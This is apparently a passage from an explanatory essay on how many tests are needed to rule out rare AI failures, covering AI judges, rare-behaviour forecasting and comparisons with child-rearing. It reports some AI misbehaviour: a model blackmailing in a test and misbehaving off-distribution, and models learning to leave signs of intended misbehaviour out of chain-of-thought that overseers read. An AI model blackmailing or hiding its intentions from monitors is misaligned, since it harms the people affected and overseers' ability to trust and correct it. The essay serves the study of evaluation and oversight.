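A developer needs about 3 million tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, and one person working full-time would take 12 years to read them. Three million is 85 to 300 times the number of corrections about harm and fairness that a child receives by the age of four, and twice the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. If the model fails once during testing, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests.

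Learning from less feedback doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, because the formula contains only the failure rate and the level of confidence. A model that learned honesty from ten examples needs as many tests as one that learned it from ten million. Needing less feedback may even increase the total number of tests, since developers can produce new versions more often and each could fail in new ways.

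A computer can do the checking when a failure is easy to define, such as whether the shipping clerk chose the fair crew. For less definite failures, developers can use an AI judge, but the judge also makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to allow for them by measuring the judge on a small set of cases with known answers:

share the judge should flag = F + (T − F) × failure rate

Here T is the share of failures that the judge flags, and F is the share of good answers that it flags. Suppose T is 90 per cent and F is 1 per cent. A model that never fails will have 1 per cent of its answers flagged, while a model that fails once in a million answers will have 1.000089 per cent flagged. No realistic test could distinguish the two models using only the flags.

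People could read only the flagged answers, about 30,000 out of 3 million. That would be much less reading, but it only works if the judge actually catches 90 per cent of failures. To check this, developers need a good collection of real failures, including the kinds the judge tends to miss, and a model that rarely fails produces very few.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit for the case where people label a random sample and a judge labels everything else. With the best possible correction for the judge's bias, the number of human labels needed for a given precision is:

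labels with a judge = (1 − ρ²) × labels without a judge

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the human work. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Developers most need help with their newest model, which is often better than any available judge.

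Another way to reduce the number of tests needed is to learn more from each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually answered it safely. They then used the ten riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method can predict behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as it tests, which would help greatly with a 3-million-query problem. But its forecasts are not guarantees, and it underestimated the risk of the riskiest query in about a third of tests.

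### Why tests must resemble use

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook, explains that the rule of three requires independent tests with a constant probability of failure. Three million rewordings of the same question are closer to one test than to 3 million. Knowing that a model almost never lies in short conversations also tells us little about whether it will lie on the third day of a long task. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

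Training a model on situations like those in a test can make the test a worse guide to how the model behaves in use. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved a model's results on their blackmail test but not its behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from the training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Similarly, a parent who rehearses "thank you" with a child before every visit to grandmother will learn little from hearing the child say it there.

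The same thing can happen by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read this chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training rewards harmless-looking reasoning, a model may learn to leave those signs out. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic made this mistake in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident.

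Looking inside a model could in principle replace many behavioural tests, because it could show whether Alice called Bob's bet to win his money or to flatter him. The tools are not good enough yet. Anthropic had AI agents judge whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents had tools for reading the model's internal activity, but none did better than an agent that saw only the transcript.

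### Where the comparison with children breaks down

A person who makes 100 decisions a day that affect others, and goes badly wrong once in a million, will do so about once every 27 years. A model with the same failure rate that answers a billion queries a day will go badly wrong 1,000 times a day. Copies of the model also share the same faults, whereas a child who learns a bad rule usually has friends and neighbours who learned a better one. But developers, unlike parents, can apply one correction to every copy and put a model through the same dilemma a thousand times.

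Parents also understand almost everything a four-year-old does. The girl's mother can see that her brother is crying. But a person reviewing a model's legal advice or a large program it wrote may be unable to tell whether the work is good. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as models improve. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one answer is better, so that a person only has to check the explanation.

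But AI judges have their own biases, such as a preference for longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that a judge's comparisons contain no information about how much of its preference comes from quality and how much from presentation, so collecting more comparisons can't separate the two. Similarly, more observations of behaviour can't separate people's values from their mistakes. If someone can give trustworthy labels, a few of them can at least test whether a proposed correction is reasonable.

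Whose values a model learns also depends on who gives the feedback. A child starts with a few caregivers but soon meets teachers, friends and strangers, who react to different things and sometimes disagree with her parents. About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that developers should choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, because annotators differ. Asking more people is fairer, but it can make learning harder. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method for a single annotator, and suggests that labels from a crowd may mix several preferences that such methods struggle to capture. Learning from Krause and Chang's small group of experts was efficient partly because the experts agreed with one another. A developer who uses fewer labels this way needs a separate reason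 to think that the group is right. Pretraining text comes from far more people, but they never see the model's answers and can't object to them.

Finally, people still face supervision as adults. Drivers face speed cameras, accountants face auditors, and most people care what their colleagues think. Even one reminder a day to behave well adds up to about 22,000 between the ages of 20 and 80, which is similar to the number of corrections about harm and fairness in early childhood. Adults' good behaviour is therefore the result of both their upbringing and decades of further supervision, so it doesn't show that a child's worth of feedback would be enough for a system that its developers then left unsupervised.

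### Optimists and sceptics

Asghari and colleagues call efficient exploration "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence" and think further research could improve on even their projected thousandfold saving. Krause and Chang think it is practical for models to search through billions of cases and for experts to judge the few hundred hardest. Kutasov and colleagues are also optimistic because, in their experience, teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour improves how it acts in situations far from its training, so people don't have to anticipate every case.

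Dorner and colleagues are more cautious because they think their result about judges severely limits the use of language models to evaluate new models that may be better than the judges. Redwood Research worries about the people and procedures as well. It expects people to struggle to keep up with oversight as AI systems do more of the work, some of it careless or untrustworthy, and argues that mistakes like Anthropic's would be much more dangerous with more powerful models.

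The optimists have better evidence about instilling values than the sceptics, who have better evidence about checking them. Most of the optimists' largest reductions in human feedback, however, come from simulated feedback or narrow tasks. The two sets of evidence are compatible, because a developer could train a model with a few thousand human judgements and then need millions of tests to rule out rare failures. The optimists' case would be much stronger if these reductions held up with real people making moral judgements, and the sceptics would have less to worry about if a tool could reliably predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity.
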